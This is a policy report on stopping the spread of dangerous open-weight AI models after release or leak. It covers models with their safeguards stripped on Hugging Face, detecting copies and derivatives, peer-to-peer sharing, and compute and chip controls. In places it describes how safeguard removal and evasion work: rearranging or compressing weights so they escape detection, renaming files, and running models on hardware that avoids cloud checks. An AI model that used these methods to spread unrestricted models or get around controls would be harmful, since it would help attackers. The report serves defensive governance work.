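In November 2026 Transformer reported on Hugging Face again in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*. 何 (2026) summarises the investigation in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. In July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

In early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that one developer had openly advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same developer stayed online, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another developer's version also stayed online, although that developer claimed in its description that it had succeeded in tests at producing ransomware and programs that record what people type.

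GLM-5.3 was strong at building exploits before anyone altered it, so the version that Hugging Face removed may have been no more capable than the versions it left online. The clearest reported difference is how the developer advertised it. If Hugging Face judges models mainly by their descriptions, an uploader can avoid removal by describing the model more cautiously.

If a platform read the policy literally and judged models by ability, it could rule out many ordinary programming models, because almost any model that programs well can write some malicious code. A platform can reasonably consider what a model is for, but that doesn't explain why it would keep one whose uploader presents it as a source of ransomware. Perhaps nobody had reported the model, or Hugging Face accepted that it had a research use.

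Counts of these models vary with the method. Garcia, May and colleagues at the security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Their paper, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), reports 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies. These totals are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

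Removing the originals would not be enough, because for every original there were about 2.4 compressed copies, often in other people's accounts. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies, so a platform could remove a large share by acting against a few uploaders. But one of those accounts had published more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, and closing it would have removed those too. Hugging Face removed another of the three, but copies of its models remained available from other sources.

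### The case for hosting these models

The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told Transformer that most of the demand came from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, agreed that unrestricted models help professionals investigate security flaws, but he also saw clear risks in giving them away. Hugging Face relied on an open model to investigate the July break-in.

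Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits were too small to justify the risks, because publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish abliteration, wanted researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

GitHub offers a precedent for hosting dangerous research material. It allows people to publish exploits and malware for security research, and restricts them only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. The comparison is limited because an exploit usually becomes less useful once people fix the flaw it targets, whereas a model may be able to write new exploits.

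Nobody has good figures on who uses the altered models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended them, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. They counted programs rather than people, so their figures neither confirm nor refute the claim that most demand comes from research.

Hugging Face could require users to request access to the models most useful to attackers, instead of leaving that choice to uploaders. Security researchers could still get these models after identifying themselves. Some of the models would leak, but the platform would no longer offer them to anonymous visitors.

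### Recognising an exact copy

After removing a model, a platform can search for other copies by their hashes. The most common kind, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Identical files always have the same code, whatever their names, and different files almost never do. After the malware discovery in November, Hugging Face disabled all five repositories by the 29th, but Cornelißen used a hash to find that Ollama, another service that distributes models, still offered one of the files.

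Hashes are easy to evade because any change to a file changes its hash. Someone can change one weight out of 100 billion, and the model will behave almost exactly as before. In some formats, changing the model's name inside the file is enough. Compression changes most of the data, so a compressed copy doesn't match either.

A platform could hash each part of a model separately. It could then recognise a copy in which someone had changed only the description or a few layers, but it would still miss a compressed copy.

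### Recognising a changed model

To find derivatives, a platform has to look for similar weights instead of identical files. Developers usually start training with random numbers, so two models trained separately have largely unrelated weights. Fine-tuning and compression tend to move existing weights only a little. One way to compare two lists of weights, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

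The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with four weights:

| Model | Weights | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52, −0.31, 0.18, −0.74 | 1 |
| Original, rounded to the nearest quarter | 0.50, −0.25, 0.25, −0.75 | 0.995 |
| Unrelated model | 0.41, 0.26, −0.40, 0.09 | −0.01 |

Rounding a model's weights changes its hash, but the rounded copy is still obviously similar to the original. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. The platform would then have to match up the two models' units before comparing their weights.

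Another method compares the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the fact that a fine-tuned model's outputs usually stay closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models. Suppose a tester gives several models the beginnings of 1,000 sentences, and the suspect model's next word matches its supposed parent's 780 times but matches the closest unrelated model's only 520 times. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The method also works when the tester can use a model but can't see its weights.

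In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the matches the method reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real parent–child pairs. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well it would work on a model the size of GLM-5.3. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder case of a model with several ancestors. One of its tests mixes a model's parent and grandparent with eight unrelated candidates.

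### A million models and a 1% error rate

A test's precision depends partly on how many of the tested pairs are related, so precision alone is not enough to work out what share of unrelated pairs the test wrongly matches. A test with 92.5% precision and an 85% detection rate would wrongly match about 7% of unrelated pairs if half of all tested pairs were related, and about 0.8% if one in ten were.

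Even a 1% error rate produces many false matches on a large platform. If a platform compares one banned model with a million unrelated ones, the expected number is:

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

Suppose instead that 1,000 of the million are derivatives and the test finds 85% of them. The platform gets 850 correct matches and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the models it flags are derivatives. At ten minutes per match, reviewing them all would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of work.

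False matches become more likely as the number of banned models grows. If the platform compares each upload with 50 banned models, each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

A second test with the same error rates but independent mistakes would reduce the false matches from 9,990 to about 100 and the correct ones from 850 to about 720. The platform could start with a quick comparison of weights, then test only the matches more carefully.

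Even when a platform correctly identifies an upload as a derivative of another model, it has to find out whether someone has removed the safeguards or made the model more dangerous before taking it down, because the derivative may be a harmless translation model.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a platform mainly for image models, is an example of what can happen after a large removal. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models there labeled "celebrity," with almost 15 million downloads in total. Many were small add-on files that let an existing image model reproduce a particular person's face.

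In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with such material. A business that needs card payments can't easily ignore payment processors, but they have less influence over volunteers who share files for free.

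Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed the models. The notice was fair to people who wanted to save legitimate work, but it also gave others time to copy the files. Hundreds of people joined a Discord chat group that collected the models, and some shared software for moving them to Hugging Face in batches.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after it changed the policy. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, or roughly a tenth:

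5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10%

The true share that survived was probably higher, because this count covers only one other platform and no private copies. The new uploads had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not have found them. Users could find them through a separate website that matched the old names and hashes to the new links. The removal therefore made the models harder to find only for people who did not know about that website.

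Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 listings for image models on eight platforms. All were for uses that at least one major platform prohibited or restricted, including sexual images and copyright infringement. Stricter rules took effect on Civitai on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large number of its listings appeared on an archive site with no published content policy. Wang and colleagues found that 11.99% of the harmful models remained available through the archive after their original platforms had banned them.

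New uploads of such models to Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are weak evidence about how the ban on models of real people affected uploads, because most of the models Wang and colleagues counted were for other purposes.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) argues that Civitai's early choices had lasting effects. A ban at launch would have left people fewer copies to save, although some developers might have gone elsewhere from the start.

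### Verifying everyone who publishes

A platform could require proof of identity from everyone who uploads a model. This would make it harder to impersonate a company or return under a new name after a ban, and it would give investigators someone to contact.

Irene Solaiman, head of public policy at Hugging Face, worries that attacks on platforms' own servers will force them to restrict access. She told a TechCrunch podcast that open source could become less open just when it had won so much public support. According to Clubic, at least nine AI development platforms reported intrusions in October 2026. Clubic adds that limiting publication to verified members would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part.

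The concern applies to dangerous models too. Some contributors have good reason to stay anonymous, for example because their employer or government might punish them, and others may lack documents that the platform accepts. An identity check would barely burden large companies. It might not deter many people who strip safeguards from models, since publishing such a model is often legal and some of them already promote their work openly.

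GitHub has tried to improve security without deciding who may contribute. It tightened the rules for publishing on npm, its library of JavaScript code, and made the tokens that give access to accounts expire sooner. These measures help when someone steals an honest publisher's account, but not when a publisher deliberately uploads a dangerous model.

A narrower rule would require proof of identity only from people who publish derivatives of models that testers have found dangerous. Most independent contributors would never have to provide it. The rule would depend on the statistical comparisons, and some honest publishers would be checked by mistake, but a mistaken check would harm them much less than a wrongful deletion.

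### Renamed files, new hosts and wrongful removals

Hugging Face could look for signs that people are using it to store models banned elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced files from the archive site to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. About 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one. Many honest users also leave out descriptions, so a missing one justifies a closer look but doesn't prove evasion.

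A platform's records can show a removal as fully successful even though the model has moved to another host. Platforms could detect such moves by sharing the hashes of models they have removed, along with the reasons. Exact copies would then be easy to find, as in the November malware case. Each platform would still have to review the model under its own rules, because otherwise one platform's mistake could get the model removed everywhere.

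Uploaders can also exploit automatic removal. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had added long lists of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of their image models. The developers called this a protection against theft. If someone copied a model and its description to a strictly moderated platform, the phrases might trigger a review or removal, even though they were unrelated to the model's capabilities. A platform that published how many removals it reversed on appeal, and why, would help outsiders spot such errors.

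## Peer-to-peer copies after a release or leak

Computers in a peer-to-peer network pass files directly to one another, so the network, unlike a hosting platform, has no central store from which files can be deleted. People already share models on one such network, BitTorrent. Another, IPFS, has attracted large libraries of pirated books, partly because files there are hard to remove.

### Finding a file by its contents

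A web address points to a place, such as a page on Hugging Face. BitTorrent and IPFS instead use an identifier computed from the file's contents, which works no matter whose computer holds the file. Sharing a model on BitTorrent takes four steps:

1. The person who shares the model runs a program that cuts it into pieces and calculates a hash of each one.
2. The program puts the file names, sizes and piece hashes into a short list called the info dictionary. The hash of this list, the info hash, identifies the model.
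3. A downloader's program looks for computers that are sharing that info hash. It can ask a tracker, a server that keeps their addresses, or a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory divided among the members' own computers.
4. The program downloads pieces from several computers at once, checks each piece against its hash and discards any that don't match. It also passes on the pieces it already has.

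A 60-gigabyte model in pieces of 16.8 million bytes has:

60 billion ÷ 16.8 million ≈ 3,600 pieces

At 20 bytes per hash, the whole list takes up about 72 kilobytes. The info hash is usually 40 characters long, so people can post it anywhere as a "magnet link".

Websites that index torrents hold only these links and lists. If a court closes such a site, users lose a place to search, but everyone who was sharing the model still has it. Closing a tracker does little more. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) explains that the tracker's address is not part of the info dictionary, so another tracker can connect the same computers using the same info hash.

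LibreAGI is a members-only tracker for AI models. At the end of November 2026 it listed 33 models, 23 of them altered to remove refusals. Its public catalogue includes every info dictionary, so that others could rebuild the network if the site closed. Members earn credit for sharing, at four times the usual rate when only one live copy of a model remains. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, says the site aims to preserve the open models most likely to disappear. All the originals were still on Hugging Face on 1 December, so members were collecting copies before anyone had tried to remove them.

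While LibreAGI is running, however, its staff have some control. They review each upload and accept only exact copies of models already public on Hugging Face under certain licences, which would exclude most leaked models. They also tell members' programs not to use the DHT, which makes it hard for outsiders to download anything.

IPFS works in a similar way. It gives each file a content identifier (CID) based on a hash, as Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues explain in *Guardians of the Galaxy* (2024). A computer looking for a file first asks the few hundred others it is connected to. If none has it, the computer searches a DHT or a faster central index for a record of which computers do. Many people use IPFS without installing its software by visiting a gateway, an ordinary website that fetches files from IPFS for them. A gateway's operator can refuse to fetch a file, but anyone with the IPFS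 software can still request it directly.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, under a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that a download link appeared on the forum 4chan the following Friday and that several torrents soon offered the models. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

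Users also put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and Meta filed takedown requests. A notice quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called one upload "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use", cautious wording given doubts about whether copyright protects weights. That GitHub page went offline, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the model. These steps worked because a company controlled each page, but nobody had similar control over the torrents.

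Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no authorised access, but anyone with bad intentions could get the model.

Derivatives of LLaMA followed within weeks. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes how Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make one called Alpaca. They took it offline over safety concerns but left the instructions for recreating it on GitHub. The makers of another derivative, Vicuna, tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who had LLaMA's weights, including from a torrent, could add the differences to them to get Vicuna.

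In July 2023 Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, which allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have influenced that decision, but Meta also had commercial reasons to compete with closed models. The leak is good evidence of how fast a restricted model can spread. No disaster is known to have resulted from LLaMA, but it was far weaker than the models that worry testers now, so the case doesn't help much in estimating the harm a leak would do today.

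A developer has more options when someone gains unauthorized access to a hosted model than when the weights leak. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few people in a private chat group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They still had access when the story came out, but Anthropic could cut them off as long as they had not copied the weights.

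### Mistral's deliberate torrents

The French company Mistral AI released models by torrent, the same way LLaMA had leaked. In September 2023 it posted a magnet link to its first model, Mistral 7B, on X, and it did the same for Mixtral 8x7B that December and Mixtral 8x22B the following April. Torrents are a cheap way to publish large files because the people who download them also help distribute them.

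Meta and Mistral had equally little power to recall their models, but Meta had more legal recourse. It could tell a platform that an upload was unauthorised. Mistral had published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it could not have objected to copies if it had later changed its mind. A leak is therefore somewhat easier to fight than a deliberate release, at least on platforms that respond to legal notices. Well-known companies also have reason to avoid a leaked model, whereas they could use Mistral's openly.

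### Why one surviving copy matters

Suppose that 100 people have copies of a dangerous model and that the authorities have a 95% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

On average, five copies would remain. To bring the chance of any survival down to 5%, the authorities would need about a 99.95% chance of removing each copy, which means missing only one in 2,000.

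The calculation is too pessimistic if some copies are likely to be deleted together. If ten companies each store ten of the copies, and each company has a 95% chance of deleting all of its copies, the chance that any survive falls to about 40%. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that nobody makes new copies. Five surviving copies that double every week would become 160 in five weeks.

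Sokoto and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured files on a list of content that IPFS operators may block. Removing a few large providers may not be enough to make these files unavailable. One computer advertised 63% of them, but only a tiny share had a single provider throughout the study. By the end, most had between five and ten providers in the central index, although some of those records may have been out of date.

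Public copies can also disappear through neglect. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* showed between one and nine seeders, or people sharing a complete copy, for each model on its popular list, although it advertises links that "can never be taken down". The 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had only one. If each seeder independently has a 50% chance of giving up within a year, the chance of losing them all is 50% for a model with one seeder and less than 1% for a model with seven. Another site, llama.garden, lets users report that a torrent has no seeders, in the hope that someone who kept the file will share it again.

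The number of seeders is a poor measure of how many copies exist. Pirate Face listed almost 500,000 downloads of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from Hugging Face, and anyone who kept the complete file could share it if Hugging Face removed the original.

### What takedowns still achieve

Research on pirated films suggests that making copies harder to find can reduce piracy. The economists Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied court orders that made British internet providers block piracy websites. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did little to reduce piracy, because users went to other sites or got around the block. In *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), they found that after providers blocked 53 sites at once in November 2014, total piracy among affected users fell by 22% and visits to paid legal streaming sites rose by 6%.

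The effect may not last. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert found that piracy in Germany fell only briefly after police closed the streaming site kino.to in 2011. New sites soon appeared, and users spread out among them, which made the next closure harder. After the authorities took down Z-Library, a collection of pirated books, another group announced that it had moved the contents to IPFS, and Sokoto and colleagues recorded a burst of new requests there.

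Takedowns probably do less against models than against films. A film fan wants something new every week and has to find a working site each time, whereas someone who wants a model for writing malicious code may need to download it only once. Film fans can also turn to cheap legal services, but a criminal has no lawful substitute if hosted services refuse the request. Removing easy links should still put off curious people who would not search for long, but it would do little to stop a skilled attacker, who can also pass the model on to others.

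### Blocklists on IPFS

Protocol Labs, the company that contributes most to IPFS, has maintained a blocklist called badbits since 2021. Anyone can email a request to add a file, and the company's staff review it. The list contains hashes of the files' identifiers instead of the identifiers themselves, so a gateway operator can check whether a requested file is on the list, but nobody can use the list to find blocked files.

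Protocol Labs usually acted on a complaint within a day, but complaints came so late that files had been available for an average of 713 days before the company added them to its blocklist. In tests by Sokoto and colleagues, Protocol Labs' own gateways blocked nearly every listed file, while those run by large content-delivery companies blocked only about 18%. Many gateways that used the blocklist still failed to block the same contents under a different identifier.

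A gateway that ignores the badbits list faces no penalty from the network, and users can switch to it when another gateway blocks a file. More operators might use the list if they knew why each file was on it. Sokoto and colleagues studied a combined list on which about 88% of the files were listed for copyright reasons. An operator who objects to strict copyright enforcement might therefore reject all of badbits, even if it also listed a model that could help build a biological weapon. The researchers recommend recording the reason for each listing and keeping separate lists for different legal systems.

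People who run ordinary IPFS computers, called nodes, can also use a blocklist. Kubo, a widely used program for running a node, has no list switched on by default, according to its documentation. If an operator adds one, the node won't download or serve the listed files. It may still help others find them, because it stores part of the DHT, unless the operator changes another setting. Even then, other nodes can usually supply the files' locations.

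Kubo also lets a gateway serve only files that its operator has chosen to host. This is simpler and stronger than blocking bad files one by one. It would suit a university sharing its own models, but not a gateway meant to give access to everything on IPFS.

### Rules on AI Horde

AI Horde is a volunteer network for running models. Volunteers lend their computers, called workers, to people who want images or text, and a central server passes each request to a suitable worker. The server's maintainers write a filter that checks for requests for sexual images of children. Each volunteer decides which models to run and whether to accept requests for adult material, and can add a list of forbidden words.

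AI Horde's maintainers can stop sending requests to workers that break the network's rules and refuse requests from users who do. These penalties matter to people who want to stay in the network, but those people can still run a model on their own computers without the filter. AI Horde can enforce its rules because its server is a central party, so it does not show that a network without one could do the same.

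*AI Goes Off the Grid* recommends that communities and several overlapping authorities share the work of governing local AI. Blocklists and worker rules fit this idea because they let members refuse to help spread a dangerous model. If enough members refused, the model could take longer to find.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely from 3D-printed parts. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down, citing export rules. The group complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

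The legal dispute lasted much longer. In 2018 the department agreed in a settlement to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. The Commerce Department's rules now cover some ready-to-print gun files, even those already on the open internet. A similar rule for model weights could deter publishers in the United States, but it would not recover copies that people already have, as the gun files show.

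Someone who downloads a gun file still has to print the parts, assemble them and buy ammunition, and the police can seize the result, whereas someone who downloads the weights of a model that writes exploits needs only a computer. Biological weapons are closer to guns, because the user still needs materials and laboratory work. A gun file also describes one weapon, while a language model has many lawful uses, so the public would lose more if it were banned. CFG argues that control could also have greater benefits for AI, because advanced AI could do much more harm than printed guns.

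### The Tornado Cash litigation

Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace payments. Its core programs run on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and since 2020 nobody has been able to alter or delete them. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the service, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Its main website went offline, and GitHub removed its code for a time. Use fell sharply, but the programs kept running.

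In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Treasury had exceeded its powers because the sanctions law covered property, and programs that nobody could control or keep others from using were not property. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of the developers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

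The ruling may not help someone who shares a dangerous model. The owner of a hard drive with weights on it can delete the file, and a court can seize the drive. Weights are also easy to alter, unlike the programs in the case.

The fall in Tornado Cash's use is an even less reliable guide. A mixer hides payments well only when many people use it, so driving away honest customers also makes it less useful to criminals, whereas a model works equally well however few people use it. Tornado Cash also needs the computers that run Ethereum, and investigators can watch its deposits on a public record, but a private copy of a model needs no such network and leaves no such record.

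### What to do after a leak

An organization that loses control of a model should notify others before it knows all the facts, and it can say in the notice that details may change. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that intruders at Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for its customers, had viewed some customers' unfinished model weights. Fireworks revealed this only after an October announcement that described a smaller intrusion.

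The notice should go to hosting platforms, government testers and firms that rent out computers. It should identify the leaked version and list its dangerous abilities. The developer can send hashed identifiers, as Protocol Labs does, so that platforms can recognise exact copies without the warning revealing where to find the model. CFG warns that countries may not have time to organise a joint response once attacks begin, so governments should agree on contacts beforehand.

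Developers and platforms should next look for derivatives and test which ones no longer refuse harmful requests or have gained new abilities. They should start with small versions that run on ordinary computers, since more people can use those.

The developer still has the model, so it can give likely targets specific warnings. If the model is good at finding flaws in browsers, the developer can run it on the main browsers and send the results to their makers. The developer can also permit security teams to use the leaked model. Without permission, careful defenders may avoid an unauthorised copy while attackers use it, as Meserole described after the LLaMA leak. In their July letter, the companies quoted by CBS News argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have.

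Repairs can reduce the harm even if the number of copies keeps growing. Suppose that a leaked model can exploit a flaw in 10,000 machines and that their owners repair half of the remaining machines every two weeks. After eight weeks, 625 are still vulnerable:

10,000 × (1/2)^4 = 625

If the owners instead repair half of those remaining each week, only about 39 are left after the same eight weeks. A biological threat may have no such quick repair, so the developer would do better to warn health agencies and synthetic DNA suppliers, who can watch for suspicious orders.

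## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Someone who has copied a model's weights still needs hardware to run them, and a large model needs a lot of it. To produce text at a useful speed, the chips must hold the weights in their own fast memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights come to about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. On data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone would fill:

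1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, or at least 18 chips

The published file is slightly larger and would need 20 chips. They also need working memory for the text the model reads and writes.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't spread its abilities on a large scale, because running the model at scale takes specialised computing power that most people can't afford. Cloud companies, chipmakers and governments can influence people who already have the weights by controlling access to that computing power.

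### Running a large model on less hardware

People can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 4, though this usually makes the model's answers worse. They can also use a smaller model trained on the large one's answers.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 chips with 80 GB each |
| Kimi K3 at 2 bits | 700 GB | 9 chips with 80 GB each |
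| A model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits | 60 GB | 1 chip with 80 GB |
| A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

Newer chips also have more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has up to 288 gigabytes, so five of them could hold what takes 18 of the older chips.

A patient user can manage with even less by leaving the weights on an ordinary drive and reading them as needed. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second would take about ten seconds per token, so a 300-token answer would take a little under an hour. Writing a million tokens, as a long hacking job might require, would take about four months.

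Limited hardware therefore mainly restricts how fast and how much someone can use a model. Advice on making a biological weapon might run to a few thousand tokens, which even this slow machine could write in a day. Building one exploit can also take little computing power, as GLM-5.3-Flash's cheap attack on Chrome showed. But an attacker who wants to break into hundreds of organisations within days, or talk to thousands of fraud victims, needs many copies of a model running at once. Controls on computing power should do more to reduce the number of attacks than to prevent a single severe one.

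### What a cloud provider can check

A company that rents out chips can start by checking who its customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes checks modelled on those used by banks, covering the customer's identity, who owns and runs the business, and the purpose of the rental. In 2023 President Biden ordered American cloud companies to verify foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Such checks discourage people who fear prosecution and give investigators a name, although a criminal may use a front company.

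Whether the provider can also recognise a dangerous model depends on what it sells. If it runs models for its customers, it handles the weights and can compare them with known models, as a hosting platform can. If it rents out whole machines, it may see only the type of chip, the hours of use, the power consumption and the network traffic. Ansari cites software that used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That software distinguishes training from other work but doesn't tell one model from another, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Protected chips make recognition harder still, because the technology that hides a developer's weights from a customer can also hide a customer's model from the provider.

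The provider can still watch for some effects of misuse. A rented machine that scans thousands of other computers for weaknesses sends out unusual traffic, and its targets may complain. Planning a biological attack produces no such traffic.

Amounts of computing are a poor warning sign. Suppose providers had to report any customer who approached 10^25 calculations, the threshold in the EU AI Act. If a chip does 10^15 calculations a second, that is:

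10^25 ÷ 10^15 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

Running Kimi K3 on 20 chips for a day takes 480 chip-hours, and Anthropic used about 2,200 to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. A threshold low enough to cover either use would also cover many ordinary businesses.

When a provider finds misuse, it can suspend the account, as cloud companies already do routinely. The customer keeps the model's weights but loses the means to run them. Providers therefore have more control than platforms that host model files, because a user needs to download the weights only once but needs chips every time the model runs.

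### Privacy and providers that do not check

A provider that inspected everything on its machines would see patient records, unpublished research and companies' secrets. Some customers choose open models to avoid this. Identity checks reveal much less, as would counting chip-hours without looking at customers' code or data, a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that Ansari describes. Providers could inspect more closely after a specific complaint and keep a record of each inspection that the customer could later challenge.

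Customers can evade limits on the size of a rental by dividing their work among several providers. Kryś and colleagues warn that providers would struggle to detect this without sharing information, and that work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly. A single copy of a very large model is harder to divide because its chips must exchange data for every token, but someone who wants ten copies can rent each from a different company.

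People who want computing power for a dangerous model can also rent it from a provider that does not check its customers. Such a provider does less damage than a person who leaks weights, because it has a limited number of chips. Governments can restrict its supply of new ones, and chipmakers can refuse to sell to it.

The United States has begun to regulate remote access to chips, though for a different purpose. Some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in other countries because they can't buy them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect in November 2026 as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would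 give Commerce explicit authority over such rentals. Because these measures depend on who the customer is and target training, they would not stop a criminal in a permitted country from renting 20 chips to run an altered copy of Kimi K3.

People who own their chips avoid cloud checks. Electricity use can reveal a large training run. Ansari notes that training BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But twenty chips that draw 700 watts each use only 14 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an office building.

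### How a chip could enforce a rule

Engineers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves, so that the rules would apply wherever the chips went. The designs differ, but enforcement would generally work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. The chip uses it to prove its identity, and the owner cannot read or change it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the basic software that controls it. It rejects any altered version.
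3. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority returns a signed licence that contains the number and a limit, such as 30 days or a certain amount of computing. Because the number changes each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.
4. The chip compares its work with the terms of the licence. It might count calculations, check which other chips it is connected to or verify the program it is running.
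5. If the licence has expired or the work breaks its terms, the chip slows down or stops.

NVIDIA's H100 chips already have built-in keys and check their firmware. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later. This resembles the third step, but Intel did not design it to resist a determined government or criminal. Under one proposal Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed.

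Another design, by the researcher James Petrie, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would check licences for itself and disable a necessary part of the chip if its allowance ran out, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The space they take up would be small. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

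10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and supervise all instructions and data that enter or leave. Governments or companies could agree on new rules and update the second processor instead of replacing the chip. It could also prove that a developer had obeyed a rule without revealing the developer's model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

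Putting the controls in one enclosure makes them easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across the chip, but it gives attackers a single target. Ansari points out that nobody has published a good estimate of how much the supervision would slow the chip. The inventors are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop.

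### Three rules that a chip might enforce

A location check is the easiest of these rules to enforce. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, and a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than:

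2 × 4,500 ÷ 300,000 = 0.03 seconds

If a chip's answer reaches the server within 0.002 seconds of the request, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Real connections are slower than light in empty space, so a useful system needs servers near the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, for less than $1 million over several years. However, someone who extracted a chip's secret key could still answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip worked in Beijing.

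A chip's location matters for export controls, but regulators can't tell from it what model the chip is running. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia can run an "uncensored" model for a customer anywhere.

A limit on large clusters is more closely related to AI. Under one proposal, chips could exchange data quickly within a fixed group, but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside it. This is meant to prevent unauthorised training of frontier models, although developers are learning to train models over slow connections. It would do little to stop people from running a model that already exists, because 20 chips are enough to run Kimi K3 and many legitimate businesses would need groups at least that large.

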